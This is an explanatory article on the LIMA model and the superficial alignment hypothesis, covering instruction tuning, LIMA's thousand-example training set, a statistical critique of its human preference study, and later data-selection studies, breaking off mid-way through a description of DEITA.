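# LIMA and the less-is-more hypothesis: can a small curated instruction set align a pretrained language model?

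## Pretraining, instruction tuning and the hypothesis

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is a language model that a team led from Meta AI presented in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to predict text, and trained it further on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses, without human ratings or reinforcement learning. When people compared LIMA's answers with those of several commercial assistants, they often liked LIMA's as much or more. The team took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability before it is trained as an assistant, and that the assistant training mostly determines how it talks.

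### What a base model does with a question

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the end. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the text in an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

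The pretraining objective treats a question like any other text, so a base model continues a question the way documents with that opening tend to continue. Sometimes the continuation is an answer, but many questions on the web are followed by something else because they appear in lists of questions, on exam sheets, or at the start of longer forum posts. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a base model that may follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe.

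Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give examples of output from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Asked what a list was for in a piece of Python code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so the answer is one of several likely continuations. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (2022), in *An AI to follow instructions*, that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as though the prompt were text on a random webpage.

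A good prompt can make a pretrained model more likely to follow instructions. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the best prefix improved its answers considerably.

Results from newer base models are harder to interpret. Hewitt and colleagues warn that developers now commonly mix instruction data into pretraining. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used a judge model to classify base models' outputs as answers or mere continuations. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when the question was in a suitable template, whereas Qwen2.5 models answered every time with no template. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise reports that Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions well. If a base model has already seen thousands of worked instructions, the fact that it quickly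 becomes an assistant is weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary text prediction.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Developers call all the training after pretraining post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which people also call instruction tuning when the data are pairs of instructions and responses. Write $x_j$ for the $j$-th instruction and $y_j$ for its response. Given $n$ such pairs, SFT looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

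$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)$$

which is the mean negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns into a sum over tokens. This is the pretraining objective again, on different data, with the scoring confined to the response. Suppose a response has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half. That response contributes $10 \ln 2$, or about 6.9, to the sum. If training lifts each token to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 1.05. Special marker tokens show the model where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins.

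The loss measures only how closely the model matches the demonstrations. It treats a response that makes the same point in other words and a response that states a falsehood the same way, as text that differs from the demonstration. Preference tuning supplies the missing information by having people, or another model, compare two or more responses to the same prompt and judge which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the judged pairs. Both methods learn from bad responses as well as good ones, and the judges only need to recognise a better answer, which is often easier than writing one.

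### Practice in early 2023

OpenAI's InstructGPT was the standard recipe, and it combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations. The contractors also ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons for training the reward model. Reinforcement learning against that reward model used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

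Other groups built instruction sets by rewriting existing language benchmarks as instructions, and these sets grew very large. In one comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such sets, FLAN and T0. *The Flan Collection* (2023) merged the most popular public collections into one. The LIMA team was referring to this practice when they wrote of "multi-million-example datasets".

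Stanford's Alpaca was much cheaper to make. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used 175 human-written instruction-output pairs as examples for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 more for under $500. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. This is weak evidence, because the raters were five of the students who had built Alpaca. Alpaca also made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was only until 1974. Alpaca seems to have learned the larger model's style more readily than its knowledge.

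How radical LIMA's thousand examples look depends on which dataset they are compared with. The set is a thousandth the size of the FLAN or T0 sample, about a fiftieth of Alpaca's set, and a thirteenth of InstructGPT's demonstrations. LIMA differed more sharply from InstructGPT in leaving out human preference comparisons than in using fewer demonstrations.

### The hypothesis and its debt

The LIMA paper's hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is a part of everything the base model might write. The frog prompt, for example, could lead to a story or to more assignments. If the hypothesis is right, alignment makes the story more likely but adds no ability to write one.

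LIMA's less-is-more claim is a practical corollary of this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct and alignment is largely about learning style, then one could "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model "with a rather small set of examples".

The hypothesis doesn't put a number on "rather small" or define "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) blame this vagueness for much of the later argument. Supporters have pointed to few examples, few changed parameters or only a prompt, without a common measure of smallness. Some critics have assumed that a model that already "has" a capability should reach its best performance after very little tuning, so they have counted every task on which more tuning helps as a refutation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a formal version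 that measures the length of the shortest program that adapts the model.

The LIMA team cite *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, by Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), for the corollary; Omer Levy is the last-named author of both papers. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a family of models with 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 12 benchmark tasks, with 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. More examples helped a great deal when the task supplied its own material. On SQuAD 2, where the answer is a span of a given passage, the 800-million-parameter T5 rose from 39.4 points with the smallest set to 78.9 with the largest. Extra examples had little effect when the model had to recall a fact unaided. On TriviaQA, the same model scored 12.0 after 32 examples and 10.7 after 2,048. Larger models did far better at recall. When the researchers deleted the answer options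 from multiple-choice questions, most of the benefit of extra examples disappeared.

Kirstain and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a question about the capital of Micronesia. If the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model can eliminate the two famous capitals and guess between the others. Without options, it must have seen the answer, Palikir, in training. They conjecture that a model can learn answering strategies, such as elimination, from a small or medium-sized training set, but cannot learn new facts that way unless the training and test questions overlap.

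This supports the hypothesis's claim about knowledge better than it supports the corollary. The T5 models were learning benchmark tasks, not conversation. On tasks where the models had to learn a strategy, scores were still rising at the largest training sizes, with SQuAD 2 gaining more than eight points between 512 and 2,048 examples. Perhaps a much stronger base model needs fewer examples, but Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned no model above 3 billion parameters.

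### Five claims that travel together

Discussions of LIMA tend to treat the following as one idea. They are five, and different evidence bears on each.

- Knowledge and capability come from pretraining. A fact or skill that a tuned model has, and that no prompt can draw out of its base model, would count against this.
- Alignment teaches only style and format. This says more, because it limits what tuning does as well as where ability comes from. It fails if tuning changes what a model gets right or what it agrees to do.
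- About a thousand examples suffice. The claim has no content until someone names the base model and says what the examples are supposed to suffice for.
- The quality and diversity of the examples matter more than their number. This could be true even if the right number were 50,000.
- Preference tuning adds little. The LIMA team put this one softly, as the greater "relative importance" of pretraining over large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

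Suppose a thousand examples do suffice. It does not follow that they taught only style, because the corollary runs in one direction: if alignment is only style, a small set should be enough. A small set that is enough might be teaching something else cheaply. Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts are toxic or malicious to some degree, and the written responses refuse them in whole or in part and explain why. If those thirteen work, the model turns down requests that it would otherwise have fulfilled, and it would be odd to file that under format. Or imagine that a thousand worked solutions get a model to reason at length, and so to solve problems it used to get wrong. The data are few, yet accuracy has changed. (One can save the style claim by calling long reasoning a format, but then it rules out hardly anything.)

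Even if a thousand demonstrations were enough to bring a model up to a given standard, preference tuning, which uses comparisons between responses, could still improve it a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the preference-tuned InstructGPT to the version with supervised training only. The LIMA study could not show how much preference tuning would add, because LIMA's preference-tuned competitors were other companies' products with different base models, and the team did not train a preference-tuned version of LIMA for comparison.

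The claim about pretraining is also older than LIMA, and OpenAI made it while being enthusiastic about preference tuning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that the procedure could teach only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues' figures support the compute part, with 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest reinforcement-learning run against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. This is suggestive, though training that uses little compute can still have important effects. More recently, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends the view that post-training brings out abilities the base model already has, but calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. It holds that post-training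 does much more than adjust the tone.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

In the LIMA paper, aligning a model means making it behave as a helpful assistant. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but during training they put helpfulness first when these goals conflicted. They describe the resulting models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" because in most cases the models follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. AI safety researchers often use "aligned" in a more demanding sense, to describe a system that reliably does what people intend and avoids serious harm, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusing these meanings.

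The two senses call for different measurements. A preference study over a few hundred prompts can measure assistant behaviour reasonably well, because what matters there is the typical response. Safety depends on the rare bad response, and a model that answers 99 requests well and the hundredth dangerously will still do well in a preference study. Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response from LIMA.

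Alpaca had already shown that a model can follow everyday instructions well without being adequately safe. Its developers found it about as good as text-davinci-003 at requests such as writing emails. They also wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and they restricted it to academic research. They later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

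## The LIMA experiment and its human preference study

Alpaca's 52,000 examples were cheap because a language model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues put their effort into a far smaller set, nearly all of it written by people. They wanted the prompts to cover as many subjects as possible and the responses to all sound like the same helpful assistant.

### Gathering a thousand examples

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 of the examples. The team sorted its communities into 75 on science, engineering and mathematics and 99 on everything else, and drew 200 questions from each group. They weighted the draw to give small communities a better chance than their size alone would. Within a community, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They then filtered for style by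 removing answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. They also removed links and images from the text.

Another 200 examples are how-to articles from wikiHow, with the title as the prompt and the article as the response. The researchers changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer" wherever it appeared. Reddit's voters often reward jokes over information, so the researchers hand-picked 150 stories and poems from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where users post premises for others to write about. They also took one example from each of 50 tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, in the Super-Natural Instructions collection and lightly edited it.

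The researchers wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves. Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, this consistent format generally improved the model's performance, and the team guessed that it helps the model form a chain of thought, much as the prompt "let's think step by step" does. That guess is in slight tension with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because if a format makes the answers better, it is hard to separate teaching format from improving what the model can do.

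The hand-written answers make up a fifth of the training examples but only about a tenth of the response tokens. They average 334 tokens, against 1,811 for wikiHow responses. Multiplying each source's average by its number of examples gives about 685,000 response tokens, just over half of them from wikiHow. WikiHow's true share may be lower, because the team trimmed texts to 2,048 tokens. LIMA therefore learned its style largely from edited how-to articles and popular forum answers.

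### Fifteen passes and a choice by eye

The team trained LLaMA 65B on the set for 15 epochs, or complete passes through the data, in batches of 32, which took about 470 parameter updates. They lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.00001 to a tenth of that. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training to discourage memorisation, at a rate that rose from zero in the bottom layer to 0.3 in the top one.

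Deciding when to stop was harder. Developers usually watch perplexity on text held out from training. If a model gives the $N$ tokens of that text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

so a model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. Rising perplexity normally means that the model has begun to memorise its training examples. With LIMA, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose as training went on, and yet ChatGPT, acting as the grader, gave the model's own answers higher and higher marks. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends in models of 7 and 30 billion parameters.

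One plausible reason is that perplexity depends on how much probability the model assigns to somebody else's wording, while users see only what the model itself writes. Its answers can improve even as it becomes overconfident about its phrasing. Because the team had no automatic signal to go by, they chose a saved version of the model by hand, from between the fifth and tenth epochs, by looking at its answers to 50 development prompts.

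Human judgement of outputs therefore played a very small part in LIMA's training. Picking one of a few saved models takes far less of it than ranking tens of thousands of responses, but anyone who repeats the recipe with 1,000 examples and no such check may get a worse model.

### Three hundred prompts and five opponents

For the test, the team took 70 questions from r/AskReddit and wrote 230 more prompts. They generated one LIMA response to each and paired it with one response from each of five other systems, all sampled in April 2023. The team made one of these systems, Alpaca 65B, by training LLaMA 65B on Stanford's 52,000 examples. DaVinci003 is OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the company had tuned with RLHF. The other three were Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.

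Crowd workers saw a prompt and two anonymous answers in random order. Zhou and colleagues asked them to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and needed help with the question. The workers then said whether answer A, answer B or neither was significantly better. The first three columns of figures below are the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report, and the last two are calculated from them.

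| Opponent | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | LIMA "equal or better" | LIMA's share of wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 67 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 56 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 44 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 24 |

How good LIMA looks depends heavily on how ties are counted. Against Claude, it won 24% of the time, tied 22% and lost 54%. If ties are added to its wins, LIMA is "equal or better" in 46% of cases, which sounds close to a draw. If ties are left out, it won about 31% of the remaining votes (24 of every 78). If ties are added to Claude's wins instead, Claude was equal or better 76% of the time. All three figures describe the same votes correctly, but the abstract Zhou and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2023 gives only LIMA's combined wins and ties: 43% against GPT-4, 58% against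 Bard and 65% against DaVinci003.

A critical 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI*, subtitled "less is less for alignment", made ties one of its main complaints. The critic pointed out that "equivalent" in the abstract only means that the annotator found neither answer *significantly* better. The critic then estimated what people would have chosen without a middle option, assuming that annotators' preference between two answers follows a normal distribution and that they call a tie whenever it falls within some distance of zero. Under those assumptions, the win and loss percentages are enough to work out what share of the distribution falls on LIMA's side of zero. By this estimate, people would prefer LIMA's answer to Claude's 34% of the time and to GPT-4's 29% of the time.

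These estimates favor LIMA more than dropping the ties would, because the method gives LIMA a share of them (10 of the 22 points against Claude). They assume that a tie means the two answers were close in quality, and there is some reason to doubt this. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets from arenas, services where people vote between two models' answers, and found that draws were more common on very easy questions and on questions with an objective answer. Ratings predicted later votes slightly better when the researchers left draws out of the rating updates. If two systems tie because both name the right capital city, the tie is weak evidence of how they compare on harder requests.

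LIMA's own figures fit that reading. The tie rate stays between 21% and 25% for all five opponents, though LIMA's win rate ranges from 53% to 18%. If ties mainly reflected how evenly matched two systems are, the comparison with DaVinci003 should have produced more ties than the one with GPT-4, but it produced fewer. Five comparisons are limited evidence, however, and Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found in other data that ties were concentrated among closely matched models.

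The tie option also hides how good the answers were, because annotators had to choose it whether they thought both responses were poor or both were excellent. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes from a service with a separate "both are bad" option. That option received 17.0% of votes and ordinary ties received 18.7%, so nearly half of the votes without a winner rated both answers as bad. The paper also reports that "both are bad" votes rose over time. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, it attributes the rest of the rise to the judges. People who read LIMA's answers today might well be less impressed than annotators were in 2023.

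### Two results too close to call

The comparison with DaVinci003 matters most to the paper's argument because a model with no preference training seems to beat one trained with RLHF. But the margin is narrow. If each of the 300 prompts received one vote, LIMA won about 132 times and lost about 105. If the two models were equally preferred, chance would produce a gap at least that wide slightly less than 10% of the time. Bard's lead over LIMA, about 126 votes to 99, is just as uncertain.

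Lee gives a rule of thumb for how many votes such a comparison needs. Let $\delta$ be the distance between a system's true share of decisive votes and one half. When the share is near one half, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ votes is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For a 90% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, $\delta$ has to be about 3.24 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 1.28 for the 90%). Setting $\delta = 3.24/(2\sqrt{n})$ and solving for $n$ gives

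$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

LIMA's share against DaVinci003 was 55.7%, so $\delta$ is about 0.057 and the comparison would need roughly 810 decisive votes, but it had only about 237. The Bard comparison would need about 730 and had 225. The other three comparisons had enough votes. Against Claude, for instance, $\delta$ is 0.19, so about 70 would have been enough.

The votes favour LIMA over DaVinci003, but they are also compatible with no difference or a slight disadvantage for LIMA. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result does not show that two models are equally good, so saying that LIMA matches DaVinci003 would be a mistake.

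The team repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, and the margins were wider. GPT-4 preferred LIMA to DaVinci003 by 54% to 23%, Bard to LIMA by 47% to 27%, and its own answers to LIMA's by 66% to 19%. Zhou and colleagues defend GPT-4 as a judge because it agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. These scores come from 50 shared examples and include half a point whenever exactly one of two annotators called a tie. Annotators who ignored the answers, called a fifth of pairs ties and split the rest evenly would score 52% on that scale, so the agreement is above chance but less impressive than it first looks. And if GPT-4, like people, is biased towards confident, well-organised prose, agreement between them doesn't show that either is judging accuracy.

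### Grading without an opponent

An answer can be better than another system's and still be poor, so the researchers also graded 50 randomly chosen LIMA answers on how well they met the requirements of the prompt. They rated 25 as excellent, 19 as passes and six as failures. The paper therefore reports that 88% of responses met the prompt's requirements.

With only 50 prompts, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% binomial intervals (Wilson's method) are 76% to 94% for answers that met the request and 37% to 63% for excellent ones, so LIMA might fail as few as 6% of prompts or as many as 24%. These intervals account for chance in which prompts were sampled but not for lenient grading, and the people who built LIMA also graded its answers. They didn't grade the other systems' answers, so we can't tell whether meeting 88% of requests was unusual for an assistant of the time.

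Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled some training example in format, such as a request for advice or for a letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar kinds of request, the researchers combined the other seven with 13 more. Of LIMA's 20 responses, four failed, seven passed and nine were excellent. Asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin about the utility company Pacific Gas and Electric, it produced a rant about rate rises and the chief executive's second yacht. Asked to order a pizza, it gave a placeholder instead of a link, then said it couldn't place the order.

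LIMA's stand-up comedy looks like elicitation. The training set had no comparable task, so the model must have learned about stand-up elsewhere, most likely from the web text it was pretrained on. Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance outside the training distribution appears similar to performance within it. With only 20 prompts, though, the interval for the failure rate runs from 8% to 42%, so the data would also fit a model that fails unfamiliar requests two or three times as often as familiar ones.

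### Thirty dialogues and six formats

Two smaller experiments show more directly what a few examples can do, because in each the researchers compared LIMA with a version of itself.

LIMA's original thousand training examples included no multi-turn conversations. The researchers tested it in ten live conversations and graded each reply. LIMA often referred back to earlier turns, but it failed 15 of 42 turns, and in six of the ten conversations it failed within three exchanges. They then collected 30 dialogues, writing ten and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA 65B again on all 1,030 examples. The new model failed 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. GAIR's public release, *Dataset for LIMA*, contains the larger training set and the 300 test prompts.

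In one conversation, the user asked where the inventor of a time machine would go first, then asked for a fictional essay about it. The original LIMA chose the Apollo 11 landing, and its essay mostly repeated that first answer. When the user complained that it hadn't described the landing, it wrote a scene in which Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. The model with dialogue training wrote a story about ancient Egypt that included a meal with Imhotep.

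Turns within a conversation aren't independent, since one bad reply can lead to another, so the drop from 15 failures to one overstates the evidence. Counting conversations is safer. The researchers judged the new model significantly better in seven conversations and tied with the old one in three. If the two models were equally good, a seven-to-nil split in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time. That is decent evidence for such a small experiment, provided the testers treated both models alike.

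The other experiment concerned answers with a prescribed structure. Early versions of LIMA answered many development questions well but couldn't reliably summarise an article as bullet points or write a text with several required parts. The team added six examples, which count towards the final thousand. They include a product page with set headings and a list of question-and-answer pairs about an article.

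Without the six examples, LIMA answered a request for a coffee-shop marketing plan with an executive summary that listed what the plan "includes", but never wrote the plan. With them, it covered all five parts the user had requested, including a monthly budget, although none of the training examples was a marketing plan. The difference was more striking in the other published case, where the version without the six examples was asked to summarise a news story about employment in bullet points and continued writing the story instead. A base model would do the same, but this model had already been trained on 994 examples of good assistant behaviour.

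Zhou and colleagues take the dialogue result to mean that the model had already learned the capability in pretraining and needed only a little supervision to bring it out. That seems right for both experiments. Thirty conversations probably couldn't teach a model to converse from scratch, and the web is full of conversations. The format experiment is weaker evidence because the team tried only "a few questions" and printed two.

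Both results are also evidence against treating a thousand examples as enough in itself. LIMA was poor at dialogue when its thousand examples included no dialogues, and with 994 examples it could not follow some fairly ordinary formatting requests. The researchers overcame each weakness by noticing it and writing examples that targeted it. Success depended on whether the set covered the kind of behaviour they wanted, and the example count doesn't reflect the work of finding the gaps. The researchers acknowledge that building such a set takes considerable mental effort, which is hard to scale up.

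### From the votes to the hypothesis

The paper claims that competing with leading systems after so little fine-tuning "strongly supports" the superficial alignment hypothesis. The experiment does support part of the hypothesis, because the thousand examples could hardly have contained the facts needed for 300 assorted questions, so most of the knowledge in LIMA's answers must have come from pretraining. But the same is true of any assistant with a small fine-tuning set, and it would still be true if LIMA had lost every comparison badly.

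The votes are weaker evidence about the relative importance of reinforcement learning, since the commercial systems had different base models. LIMA's apparent lead over DaVinci003 could mean that RLHF adds little, or equally that LLaMA 65B was a better base model by enough to make up for having no RLHF.

Alpaca 65B is the only opponent that shares LIMA's base model, and LIMA clearly beat it. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on 52,000 examples can give worse results than fine-tuning on 1,000. The comparison doesn't show why, because the two sets differ in who wrote the answers and what the prompts ask for, as well as in size. The team tried to separate the effects of diversity, quality and quantity in experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model. The study also didn't include LLaMA 65B itself, with a good prompt and no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of LIMA's performance came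 from the thousand examples.

The test prompts may also have suited LIMA, because members of the team wrote 230 of the 300. Group A wrote prompts for training and development and Group B wrote prompts for the test, but they admit in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups", which led to "certain shared priors". Group B's idea of a natural request was probably closer to Group A's than a stranger's would have been. Alpaca had no such advantage. The commercial systems may have had a larger one, since, as Zhou and colleagues point out, their developers might have trained them on millions of real users' prompts. Separate results for the 70 Reddit questions would have helped show how much this matters, but the paper gives only the totals.

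*MetaAI* raised a different objection, that the team ran no standard benchmarks. The critic argued that votes on 300 answers are a poor measure of what users care about, such as whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write Python code that meets its specification. The omission seemed even stranger because human evaluation costs far more than running a benchmark. The critic also thought that researchers should measure many things, since a single measurement often fails to capture what they meant to measure.

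Some readers of the post defended the LIMA team. One considered human evaluation better than most benchmarks because test questions may have leaked into the training data, crowd-sourced tests contain mistakes, and scores are hard to interpret when designers select questions because existing models get them wrong. The same commenter thought that competing with GPT-4 at all was impressive because it was the best model available. Another objected that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, measures capability, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve. The critic agreed that MMLU isn't an alignment benchmark and said it was only an example of using the standard test for whatever one wants to measure.

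The defence of human evaluation is reasonable if the question is whether people will like an assistant, but less so if the question is whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is true. The hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning will barely change scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, which makes those benchmarks a good way to check it. The team could have tested LLaMA 65B on one before and after fine-tuning. Similar scores would have supported their claim about knowledge more directly than votes between LIMA and Bard could, and a large change in either direction would have counted against it.

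## Experiments on the quality, diversity and amount of data

To find out why a small training set like LIMA's was effective, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments, changing one property of the data at a time. Other researchers have since studied the same question with other data and models. Most of them agree that a few thousand examples can do much to align a model, but they disagree about whether those examples need to be carefully chosen.

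### The LIMA team's ablations

The LIMA team ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one ingredient to see how much it matters. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on several training sets, using the same settings each time. Each set had at least 2,000 examples because the small model trained less stably on 1,000. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

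The LIMA paper tests quality by comparing a model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples selected with the usual filters to one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples. The model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. To test diversity, the paper compares the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher, though the paper acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways.

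The quality filters select for length and style as well as high scores, and ChatGPT's grading instructions favour some of the same features. A clear and complete answer that lacks detail earns a 3, and only an answer with headings, bullet points or numbered lists can earn a 6. Some of the half-point gain from filtering may therefore reflect longer and tidier answers rather than better ones. This bias is less likely to explain the diversity result, because the model trained on WikiHow articles scored lower even though they are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers and full of headings and steps.

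To test quantity, the team kept doubling the filtered Stack Exchange set until it was 16 times its original size. ChatGPT's grades stayed flat.

This plateau is the most direct evidence in the LIMA paper that more data doesn't help, but it is narrow. All the extra examples came from one source, so each doubling mostly gave the model more of what it had already seen. The team concluded that quantity has to grow together with diversity, but they didn't train on a set in which both grew, so it remains a conjecture that more data would then help. They also didn't vary the quantity for the 65-billion-parameter model. And ChatGPT was the only grader. It had no reference answers, so it could easily have missed an improvement in accuracy. (On some benchmarks with checkable answers, researchers have found that scores keep rising as a power law in the number of examples.)

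### The thousand longest responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected training data with almost no work, by keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these examples and, separately, on LIMA's 1,000. GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to about a thousand prompts from five test sets, judging each pair in both orders because model judges tend to favour one position.

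GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the thousand examples with the longest responses 46.3% of the time and the model trained on LIMA's data 28.3% of the time. Excluding ties, the model trained on the longest responses won 62% of comparisons. Google's PaLM 2 also preferred that model. Training on the same thousand examples gave better results than training on the full Alpaca set or on the thousand Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated most highly.

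Model judges are also known to like long answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the result:

- They stopped the models trained on the other two Alpaca sets from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which brought their answers to a similar length. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses.
- They used prompts to make Mistral 7B models write answers of nearly equal length, with the same outcome.
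- They doubled the maximum answer length for their best model. Its answers grew by more than a third, and its win rate on a standard benchmark barely moved.
- They collected 425 human judgements and told the evaluators to ignore length. The longest thousand had a 71.0% win rate against the full Alpaca set.

Together, these checks are good evidence that the longest thousand examples are better than all 52,000. The evidence that they are better than LIMA's examples is weaker, because every length-controlled comparison and every human vote was against a model trained on Alpaca data. For the comparison with LIMA, the paper relies on the two models having written answers of similar length on the five test sets. However, on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the longest-response model's answers were about a third longer than the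 LIMA-trained model's.

The advantage over LIMA also depends on the base model. With Llama 2 13B, LIMA's data gave a better AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate than the longest responses (5.64% against 4.80%). With Mistral 7B, it gave a better score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10 (6.18 against 5.80). The longest responses did clearly better than LIMA's data only after ChatGPT had criticised and rewritten each one. Averaged over three base models, the rewritten set won 59.9% of comparisons with LIMA's and lost 20.2%.

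The crude rule of picking the thousand longest responses from Alpaca, a cheap dataset, produced a training set about as good as one that experts had assembled by hand. This supports the claim that a thousand examples suffice, but weakens the claim that they need careful curation. The reason the rule works is less clear. Length can't be the whole explanation, because LIMA's training responses are on average more than twice as long as the ones picked from Alpaca. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain it either, since ChatGPT gave most of the long responses a middling 3.5 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses are harder to memorise, which forces the model to learn their style. They show that training loss falls more slowly on the longest examples than on short or random ones, which supports this explanation. But they concede that nobody knows which features of a fine-tuning set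 matter most.

### Scoring examples automatically

Other researchers have tried to automate the judgements that the LIMA team made by hand. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 responses from 0 to 5. They then trained a model on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, using Alpaca's training script.

GPT-4 rated the model trained on the filtered data higher than one trained on the full set, on all four sets of test prompts and at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The filtered model also beat one trained on about 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so the gain came from the choice of examples and not just from using fewer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 might favor the same kinds of answers, so the human comparison is a useful check. Three people judged 160 pairs of answers by majority vote, and the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost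 33. If the two models were equally good, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

This method scores each example separately, so it could fill a training set with near-copies of one good example. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEITA, which also takes into account how complex the instructions are and how much the examples differ from one another. DEITA works in four steps.

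1. ChatGPT takes 2,000 Alpaca instructions and rewrites each one five times, making it more complex each time. It then scores all six versions side by side, because it tends to give nearly everything the same mark when it scores examples one at a time. A small LLaMA model learns to predict these complexity scores.
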